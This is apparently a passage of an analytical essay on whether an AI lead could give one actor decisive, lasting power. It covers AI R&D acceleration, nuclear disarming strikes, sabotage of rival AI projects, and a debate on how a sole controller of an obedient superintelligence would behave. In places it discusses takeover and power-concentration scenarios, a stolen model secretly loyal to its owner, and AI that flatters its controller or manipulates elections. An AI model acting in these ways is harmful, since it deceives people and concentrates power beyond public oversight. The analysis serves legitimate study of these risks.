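The best evidence that something like this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

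The doubling is a rough figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

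Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both more computing power and better software. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both experiments and labour. If these also matter equally, and the company can't run more experiments, tripling the pace of software improvement takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

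In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts after reading METR's assessment. They now think AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep making itself much better on a roughly fixed supply of chips. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Erdil is right, the size of a lead will probably depend more on who can buy and power the most chips, and rivals can compete for those.

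At the doubled research speed METR estimated, A's six-month lead would be worth only one year of progress at the normal pace. The coalition in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example had a lead of 20 to 30 years. To match that with research running ten times faster, A would have to start two to three calendar years ahead. So the case for a runaway leader depends on acceleration that hasn't happened yet, although it could happen soon.

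Theft could also end a lead suddenly. Paul Christiano told Patel that China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the finished model. Delaney notes that China might still lag because it has fewer chips. With a tenth of the computing power, a thief could run only a tenth as many copies. The thief would also have to worry that the stolen system was secretly loyal to its original owner.

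### Dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can overpower others but can't stop a nuclear rival from retaliating. A new generation of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure might give a state this advantage. A "strategic monopoly" also ends nuclear deterrence, leaving every rival at the mercy of the state that holds it.

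For many purposes a controller would not need a strategic monopoly. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If the upstream country in the dam dispute isn't one of them, and has no ally willing to risk nuclear war over the dam, the downstream president doesn't have to disarm anyone. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country far ahead in AI could pick and win proxy wars without much fear of a nuclear response. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

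Foreign nuclear missiles would protect the controller's own citizens even less, because no government would start a nuclear war to restore elections in another country.

Nuclear deterrence can still protect a weaker state's most important interests. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital, because they can threaten to escalate. Deterrence works best against an invasion or an ultimatum, and a state would find it hard to threaten nuclear war over an election campaign that was persuasive enough to raise suspicion.

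### What a disarming strike would take

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, listed three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the communications leaders use to order retaliation, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles. An attacker would probably combine them.

Submarines are the hardest target. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks nearly all radar, so navies mostly rely on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint clues, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances from steel hulls, and wakes that show up in satellite radar images. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests covering the oceans with radar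 satellites and adding satellites with lasers that could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

The defender would respond, and Winter-Levy mentioned jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keeping the real ones in well-protected waters near home. The side hunting submarines has had the upper hand before, when the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But a disarming strike requires finding every submarine at the same moment.

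Weapons on land pose different problems:

- **Mobile launchers.** Russia and China carry some missiles on large trucks, which hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels and don't stay anywhere for long. The radar satellites that search for submarines could also search for these trucks, which are easy to destroy once found.
- **Silos.** Everyone knows where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. The defender can also launch its missiles before the attack lands. To reduce the warning time, an attacker could fire from submarines along a flattened path, which covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.
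- **Command systems.** A government can cut these off from outside networks, so hacking might not work. If it feared that an attack would kill its leaders, it could authorise more people to launch. It could even build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order, although this would greatly increase the danger of an accident.

Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate option, in which a weaker state hides a stockpile of bombs in a remote place and threatens to detonate them there, hoping the climate damage would ruin the attacker too. Missile defences couldn't stop these bombs because they would never be launched.

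Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's 1,000 warheads would leave 50, more than the thirty or so that McNamara thought had deterred the American government in 1962. The attacker's missile defences would then have to stop those 50. The table shows the chance that none gets through, assuming that the defences are equally likely to stop each warhead and that each interception is independent of the others.

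| Share destroyed in the strike | Warheads left | Chance that none gets through if defences stop 90% | Chance that none gets through if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 99% |

In the earlier example of a leader who stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000, a first strike was worthwhile only if the chance of success was just over 99%. Even the best case in the table falls slightly short of that. The real odds also change less smoothly than the table suggests, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who missed only one submarine might therefore face 200 warheads instead of 50.

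Nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real target, and much of what deters leaders is doubt about whether it would work. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president today probably wouldn't, but one whose superintelligence had been right about everything else for years might. A mistaken belief that the rival was defenceless would weaken deterrence as much as a true one.

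### Whether an AI lead could make it possible

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The argument compares the price of each weapon one side adds with what the other side must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it would make sense to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

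Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because much of that cost pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. A tenfold cost reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A larger saving would also require much cheaper parts and production. A superintelligence might achieve this, but it would probably have to redesign factories as well as replace engineers.

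Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that each improvement in attack would prompt a countermeasure. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least another 20 years. Pimpale replies in effect that a country behind in AI would lose this contest, because each new silo might cost it more than the attacker would spend on defeating it. The country behind could ask for a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors, but the country ahead would have little reason to sign one.

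The disagreement is largely about time. Lalwani accepts that a very fast improvement in AI could change the answer. For the next few years, the sceptics have the better case, because somebody would have to build, launch and test thousands of satellites and drones, and rivals would see the satellites go up. The sceptics' case weakens as the lead grows. If the leader's research ran ten times faster, it could do twenty years of research in two, while the defenders would still be designing countermeasures at the old speed.

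A disarming strike might also kill far fewer people than it once would have. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Eisenhower rejected a preventive war because there wouldn't be enough bulldozers to clear the bodies off the streets. Pimpale estimates that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands. A leader who shared Eisenhower's objection would then have less reason to hold back.

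Retaliation also requires a leader who is willing to order it, and this may be the weakest point of deterrence. Pimpale notes that a country whose leader is a known pacifist is more vulnerable to attack. A controller who could influence elections might help such a person win office in a rival country, which would then not launch its missiles even if attacked. This would be much cheaper than searching the oceans for the rival's submarines.

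### Sabotaging a bid for monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act long before anyone could attempt a disarming strike. A government that sees a competitor racing towards superintelligence would fear that the competitor might lose control of the system, or keep control and use it. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it would sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If every great power expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, each has little reason to attempt one.

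The sabotage would start quietly and could escalate:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training data or the model itself.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Large AI projects are currently easy to attack because data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They also recommend building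 data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that those that only run chatbots aren't attacked.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, using China and the United States as the example:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has a superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
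| If so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works roughly as described. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but they may not be. For instance, Chinese leaders would be more willing to attack if they were confident that the Americans would give way.

One difficulty is that finding a data centre doesn't show how capable its software is. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that the current type of AI model will lead to superintelligence, so they might not be looking for the danger.

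Rivals would also struggle to decide when to attack, because the United States could add computing power gradually, with no single step that seemed worth a war. Delaney thinks China could respond gradually too, using a few small cyberattacks to show the Americans what it would not tolerate. This seems reasonable if each side reads the other's signals correctly, but American officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

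The most serious objection is the danger of escalation, because missile strikes on American soil could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A nuclear power has to respond only after an attack, when it has little left to lose, but a government carrying out MAIM has to attack in peacetime, which is closer to preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, even though China was far weaker. Covert sabotage has a better precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, but Iran continued its programme.

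Sabotage could prevent or delay sole control, but it would do little to restrain someone who already had it. Once a superintelligence exists, its controller can copy it, hide the copies and use them to stop further attacks. Mutual nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on acting early, because each side can retaliate whenever the other strikes.

China might feel less need for sabotage if it could trust the winner. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. But such a system would no longer be fully obedient, and American leaders might not want to limit themselves in this way.

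### How long sole control could last

The American atomic monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union built a bomb and no American president used force to prevent it. A controller of a superintelligence who showed the same restraint might lose their monopoly within months. Keeping it would mean stopping every comparable project in the world. Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage partly as the ability, and a plausible willingness, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own.

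Anyone who still had sole control ten years later would therefore almost certainly have interfered with other people's research, whether by treaty, sabotage or force, because otherwise competitors would soon have emerged. A controller unwilling to interfere would be the most reassuring kind but also the least likely to keep sole control, so even a well-meaning controller has a reason to act quickly. Pimpale expects someone in that position to take the first workable opportunity, since waiting would give others time to catch up.

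Nuclear-armed leaders also lose power when they die, retire, lose elections or fall to a coup. A superintelligence could weaken each of these limits on its controller's time in office. It could detect plots, supply loyal forces and help the controller win elections, and it might find treatments that extend the controller's life.

If a ruler has a 5% chance of losing power each year, the average reign is 20 years and the chance of lasting a century is about 0.6%. If a superintelligence cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the average reign would be 1,000 years and the chance of lasting a century about 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real risk would change over time, but they show that control doesn't have to be perfectly secure to outlast every government in history.

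Even the controller's death might not end the monopoly. The controller could tell the system to obey a named heir, or leave it permanent instructions, such as to preserve the existing order and accept no new commands. Under permanent instructions, the system would still be carrying out a human's wishes, but nobody alive could change them, so in practice it would be a sovereign superintelligence with a dead person's values.

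Control might not be permanent. Members of a small controlling group could fall out, and the system would need some way to decide whose orders counted. A controller could also choose to give up power, perhaps to an elected body. Hendrycks and colleagues write only that a first mover's advantage might last "for years—or indefinitely", and no historical case shows which is more likely. But every limit on the American nuclear monopoly came from something outside the president's control, such as Soviet scientists, voters and old age, whereas a sole controller could command a system able to work against all of them.

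### If several controllers coexist

If two or three governments each had an obedient superintelligence and none could disarm the others, no single government could easily take over the world, and each would again have reason to fear retaliation. We could then infer as little about their leaders' character from their restraint towards one another as we can from the restraint of the Cold War.

If rival governments each had an obedient superintelligence, their own citizens would be hardly any safer. Each government could still replace its soldiers, police and officials with machines, and a foreign superintelligence would not give those people back their power to refuse. Competition might make citizens less safe, because a government that kept humans in these jobs could fall behind. Citizens would be better protected if courts, legislatures and several companies in their own country had comparable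 systems, as long as no one person could take control of them all.

Countries without a superintelligence would remain exposed too. If the only rival power able to protect the upstream country had no interest in its river, the president could still get the water. The powers might also agree to stay out of one another's regions, so that each could do as it liked in its own. Covert uses of AI would be as hard to trace as before, although a rival superintelligence would be better at noticing them.

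Peace among the controllers would depend on whether their systems could survive an attack. If either of two governments could shut down the other's superintelligence by striking first, each would have reason to strike before the other did, like Schelling's gunfighters, and the speed of their machines might leave them only minutes to decide. Each could protect itself by hiding backup copies, much as nuclear powers hide submarines. But hidden copies would make it nearly impossible for inspectors to check that nobody was secretly building a stronger system.

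## How people might act when no one can stop them

If the president in the dam dispute has no rival to fear and no helpers who could refuse an order, the upstream farmers' future depends mainly on what the president wants. Few people have closely examined what someone in that position would do. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, debated it with a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it. Over a month they exchanged private drafts about ten times, each revising his statement to answer the other's, and they still disagreed when they published.

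### Herd's case for secure power

People usually say that power corrupts. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that the struggle to win and keep power does the corrupting, and that secure power would make most people better. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The argument goes like this:

1. Most people are "basically good", meaning only that they wish others well more than they wish them harm.
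2. Rulers have mostly been cruel for practical reasons. They feared rivals who might kill them and their families, they wanted wealth that only their subjects could produce, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear.
3. A sole controller of an obedient superintelligence would have no dangerous rivals, no need of anyone's labour and an adviser that tells the truth.
4. Generosity would cost the controller almost nothing.
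5. The controller would have decades or centuries to reflect, and would probably become kinder and more consistent over that time.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%. He thinks there is a 1 to 10% chance that the people most likely to gain control are truly horrible, in which case the outcome would be too, and no amount of safety or good advice would help. He says he is very uncertain. He would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until we understand the dangers better, and he defends a single controller only as perhaps the least bad of the likely options.

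The fourth step is the most persuasive. If the controller's economy were a thousand times the size of today's, 0.1% of it would equal everything the world now produces. Someone who cared only slightly about strangers could therefore make all of them rich. But they could be rich without being free, since the president could give every upstream farmer a fortune and still choose the upstream government. Herd counts a future locked into one ruler's traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy, though many people would disagree.

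The evidence for the second step is thinner. Herd's main example is Russian serfdom. Nobles squeezed their serfs for money, in some cases because the nobles were close to ruin, and deliberate sadism seems to have been much rarer. He admits that everything he knows about the period came from two AI models. His example of bad information is a Soviet party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production. The official had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years, and then killed himself. Herd thinks mismanaged famines have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has.

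Accurate information doesn't always help, though. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, wrote Mao Zedong a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country. Mao purged him and pressed on, and the famine got worse the following year. Mao seems to have seen the letter as a challenge to his leadership, so Herd could reasonably blame rivalry. But a secure controller might also dislike being told they had made a terrible mistake.

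### Cousin_it's case against it

Cousin_it expects terrible outcomes but gives no probabilities. He argues that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler's power was more absolute and less accountable. His example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time.

One objection is that Leopold needed Congolese labour, while a controller with a superintelligence would not need human labour. Cousin_it answers that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, but still took their land. A controller might be rich enough to spare some land and resources for favourite creatures, but might prefer to create new ones, or to keep some of us and discard the rest.

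A benevolent controller could also be dangerous. Someone with strong religious or political beliefs could impose them on everybody, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy. According to cousin_it, the system's wisdom probably wouldn't help, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose a yes-man AI. He cites the American government's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude. A ruler surrounded by flattery might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

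Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter its controller only if the controller asked it to. People usually deceive themselves without noticing, but someone who has told a machine to soften its criticism will remember doing so. This is a good point about an honest system, but it assumes that controllers would be ashamed of having asked, and many powerful people have looked back with satisfaction on dismissing their critics.

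Despite their debate, the two writers would both rather have no superintelligence, or one that acts on good values and doesn't obey a particular person.

### Comfort, admiration and advice

Some readers who joined the debate thought Herd was too optimistic about reflection. One argued that people often improve because something in their lives goes wrong, and that a controller with endless entertainment might never bother to improve. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and matures only if they ask to. Such a child seems unlikely to become a good adult, and an adult with unlimited power might be in much the same position.

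Herd thinks that almost anyone would sooner or later ask for help in becoming wiser. The same reader objected that the controller might make some other life-changing request first. Let a be the chance on any given day that the controller makes the wise request, and let b be the chance that he or she makes one that rules out further change, such as asking to feel permanently certain of being right. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that the wise request comes first is

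a / (a + b)

If b is ten times a, that probability is about 9%, however long the controller lives. A longer life makes the controller more likely to ask for one or the other, but doesn't affect which comes first.

Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A controller might want to shape culture to be admired by everyone. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but he thought the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. He also thought that using the system to make everyone admire the controller might not do much harm. I find the second claim very hard to accept, because people who had been made to admire the controller could no longer point out the controller's mistakes.

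The system's advice would matter too, even if it obeyed every order. One reader noted that it could push its controller towards careful moral philosophy, but could just as easily explain, correctly, that they would feel more fulfilled as a Confucian or a Scientologist. Another imagined a good person who wants "incentives" that make bad people's lives miserable until they reform. This person feels uneasy about the plan and asks the superintelligence to rephrase it until the feeling goes away.

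In the harshest response, a reader accused Herd of "wishful thinking". The reader argued that being willing to hurt others for a small profit or pleasure is what makes people bad, so showing that tyrants had such motives doesn't excuse them. Herd answered that a controller would no longer have any profit to make. Both points are fair. Removing temptation makes people behave better, but someone who behaves well only for lack of temptation may behave badly as soon as it returns.

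### Far stronger powers in history

Historical cases can test Herd's argument only to the extent that rivals and scarcity were absent.

| Case | Rivals | What the stronger side wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquerors in Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Local armies, one another and the Spanish crown | Gold, land and labour |
| Leopold II in the Congo, 1885–1908 | Other colonial powers; few within the Congo | Ivory, rubber and people to collect them |
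| The United States after 1991 | No equal, though Russia kept its nuclear arsenal | Mostly security and influence |

In the online reading group run by KatjaGrace, one participant cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease had killed many defenders, and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards, wrongly expecting to stay in a favoured position afterwards. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, did keep some privileges for generations, but as Spanish subjects.

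The conquerors ruled brutally. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and had him killed anyway. Spanish settlers received the right to demand labour and tribute from whole communities. But neither conqueror was secure. The governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, and followers of a former partner murdered Pizarro. In 1542 Charles V, who was far richer and an ocean away, banned the enslavement of native people and restricted the settlers' rights over them. This fits Herd's view that rulers are kinder when they need less, although Charles also wanted to stop the settlers from becoming independent lords. After settlers in Peru rebelled and killed his viceroy, he withdrew some of the restrictions.

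Leopold's Congo is a harder case for Herd. Leopold owned the colony personally and never visited it. His agents took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber, and his soldiers cut off hands to prove that they hadn't wasted bullets. Historians disagree about the death toll, but many estimates are in the millions. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch, and the country gave all adult men the vote during his reign. The contrast supports cousin_it, because the same person ruled both places in the same years. But racism, distance and the price of rubber also affected how Leopold treated the Congolese.

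Scarcity explains Leopold's early conduct better than his later conduct. He was short of money in the early 1890s and had to borrow from the Belgian state. The rubber boom then made him rich, and he spent the profits on palaces and monuments while the forced labour continued. A superintelligence could have made him all the rubber he wanted without hurting anyone. But his ambitions grew with his wealth, and those of a person controlling a superintelligence might too. If that person came to want things that only people can supply, such as obedience or worship, no amount of wealth would be enough.

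The United States after the Cold War comes closest to a power with no equal and no serious material need. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that its lead would bring peace because it was too large for any other state to challenge. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the country had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

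Both are partly right. The great powers didn't fight one another, but weak states that quarrelled with Washington no longer had a superpower to protect them. American leaders fought to expel Iraq from Kuwait, to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, and to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. These wars were not mainly about plunder. Herd could blame the invasion of Iraq on fear and bad information, and both played a part. The war in Kosovo suggests that a powerful government will also use force for reasons it considers kind.

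The same government paid for HIV treatment abroad through a programme that began in 2003, and American officials credit it with saving about 25 million lives. This is a huge example of the generosity Herd describes, which costs the giver little. In 2025 a new administration abruptly froze foreign aid, disrupting treatment in many countries for patients who had no vote in the decision. Someone who controlled a superintelligence could withdraw help just as easily.

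Oil states offer another test, because their rulers can live on oil money and depend less on their subjects' work. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, and treat the foreigners who do most of the work far less well. Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, has ruled since 1979. Oil made his country one of the richest in Africa per person, yet much of the population stayed poor. A French court convicted his son of spending embezzled money on a Paris mansion and luxury cars. Obiang has had to worry about coups, so he isn't secure in Herd's sense. But many people went without clinics and clean water that he could easily have afforded to provide.

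### Experiments on power and selfishness

Unlike historians, psychologists can give power to people chosen at random, so they can separate what power does to people from what kind of people seek it.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments at a Swiss business school. In the first, 162 of 478 students became leaders and divided real money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say in the split. Leaders could keep the default split, share more equally, or choose a selfish option that gave them 50 extra points but cost their followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180.

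The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose either selfish option:

| | Three options | Four options, including the very selfish one |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power wasn't the only thing that changed when the rate doubled from 39% to 78%. With three followers, the ordinary selfish option took only 20 points from each of them instead of 60, so leaders may have felt they were doing little harm to anyone. The fourth option also offered a much bigger reward. Both differences would apply to a sole controller, who could gain enormously from small losses spread over billions of people.

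The second experiment had 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each and earned about $59 on average. Beforehand, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and told everyone the result: only about 3% chose the selfish option. Some leaders then received two more followers and, later, the very selfish option. The rest kept one follower and three options. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with less power never chose a selfish option in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power.

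Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but they too behaved worse as their power grew. Behavior worsened most among leaders with high testosterone.

These leaders had no rivals, faced no punishment and knew exactly what each choice would do. The experiments therefore removed most of what Herd blames for cruelty, leaving only the wish for more money. Many leaders still broke a rule they had just endorsed. Herd can reply that a controller with unlimited wealth wouldn't want the money. That may be true, but then his argument depends almost entirely on abundance.

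*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. Having more options again made leaders more selfish. Having more followers made their moral reasoning less principled, but there was only suggestive evidence that this led to more selfish choices. Giurge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Michel Handgraaf and others with a more hopeful result. People generally became more selfish as they gained power over someone else, but the effect weakened when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people feel responsible for someone who is totally helpless. A sole controller would have that kind of power over everyone, so this is some of the best experimental evidence for Herd's view.

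Power may also affect different people in opposite ways. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied 173 working adults and 102 students. They first measured moral identity, which is how important it is to a person to be caring, fair and generous. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the students wrote about a time they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

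Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Those who had written about power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong, so writing about power made the first group greedier and the second more generous. This would be good news if we could choose a controller with a strong moral identity. But the students only remembered having power, and they had a selfish reason to hold back, since an empty pool would cancel the lottery. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual power over real money and found that honesty gave no such protection, so I give their result more weight.

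Studies that ask people to recall a time when they had power have produced mixed results. A well-known 2006 study found that doing so made people worse at taking someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat the study. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found a trend in the expected direction in only one of their samples, and no clear effect overall.

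Another study distinguished power over others from freedom from their influence. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated it with 295 people instead of 113 and found only some of the original effects, and those were much smaller. A reply, *Social and Personal Power*, argued that the new results largely supported the old ones and attributed the differences to an unreliable measure and changed instructions. Lammers and colleagues think the recall method works best on people who can easily remember having had power, which might explain some of the failures to replicate. Even so, experiments that give people real power are more trustworthy.

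### Who would get the position

Herd's first step is about most people, but nobody will choose a sole controller at random. The most likely candidates are heads of AI companies, heads of government and the people around them, all of whom have already competed hard for power and won.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent enough to do something horrible with unlimited power, and that such a person is ten times as likely as anyone else to become the controller. The chance that the controller is malevolent is then

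(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

If malevolent people are only twice as likely to succeed, the chance is about 2%. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. His range of 1 to 10% roughly matches this calculation.

In ordinary organisations, the link between malevolence and success seems fairly weak. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), in which Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many earlier studies, found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. But most of those studies concerned everyday leadership, and the prize would be much larger in a contest for a superintelligence. Ruthless people might try much harder to win, and rivals might drop out rather than do what winning required.

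Mead and colleagues (2018) found that power made people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and especially more likely to feel entitled to exploit others. Mead told PsyPost (2018) that about 85% of the participants, those with low or average testosterone, didn't become narcissistic. She concluded that power has its worst effects on the people who want it most and are most likely to get it. If she is right, an experiment that gives people power at random understates the danger.

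The rules of a position affect who seeks it. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students to roll dice and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Researchers in Denmark, where officials have few chances to take bribes, used a similar test and found that honest students were more drawn to public service. A country could therefore improve its chances of getting a decent controller by making the position unattractive to selfish people, for example with strict oversight and limited terms. But it would have to do so before anyone gained sole control.

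Some decent people would also lose sole control by refusing to stop others from building comparable systems. Herd expects good people to get over their reluctance once the system tells them that the alternative is disaster. Perhaps they would, but a selfish person would be just as glad to hear that they had to stay in charge for humanity to survive.

### One controller, a few or many

Herd thinks that sharing a superintelligence widely, to avoid depending on one person's character, would be even more dangerous than leaving it under one person's control. People could use such systems to invent new weapons or build still stronger AI, so a single vicious owner could do worldwide harm. He compares powerful AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. Preventing such harm would require close surveillance of everyone's computers and workshops, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated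 power that sharing was supposed to prevent.

Cousin_it replies that defenders would have AI too. A government could shoot down a terrorist's drone with a better drone, and someone else's system could find a cure for a home-made virus. He thinks ordinary people would mostly use their AI to look after themselves and to resist oppression on a small scale. He also cites India, which suffered repeated famines under British rule and no comparable ones after independence. That is good evidence for sharing political power, but weaker evidence for sharing AI, which, unlike votes and newspapers, could be used to manufacture a plague.

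Herd answers that defence would have to work against every kind of attack, while attackers would need only one weapon that nobody could stop. I think he is right about widely shared superintelligence, though his argument doesn't apply to weaker systems. He himself says that sharing today's models, and perhaps the next generation, probably makes the world safer.

A small group might avoid both dangers. Suppose 5% of the people who could gain control would do something terrible with it, and that their characters are independent of one another:

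| Arrangement | Chance that someone can and would do something terrible |
|---|---|
| One controller | 5% |
| Five controllers who decide by majority vote | about 0.1% |
| Twenty controllers, each able to act alone | 64% |

The group of five looks by far the safest because three of its members would have to be terrible. Herd agrees that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, if no member could gain by seizing power from the others. But the assumption that members are independent is doubtful. Five members of a dictator's inner circle are likely to share the dictator's faults, and one of them may dominate the others. The figure for twenty controllers is too pessimistic if they can stop or deter one another. If "many" controllers means millions of people, the same figure is much too optimistic.

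A group might also be more generous. If each member controlled a share of the wealth, one kind member could support everyone outside the group, whatever the others thought. That works only while the members can't take one another's shares. Cousin_it fears that competing controllers will have to spend everything on winning, so those who spend the least on ordinary people will win.

One reader proposed an arrangement closer to what AI companies do now, in which many people use a powerful system but can't make it build weapons. Nobody could take control of it alone, and the public would have more say over its limits. A single system could then benefit everyone without fully obeying any one person. Its safety would depend on who could change the limits, so they would need to be numerous and independent enough that no faction could control them.

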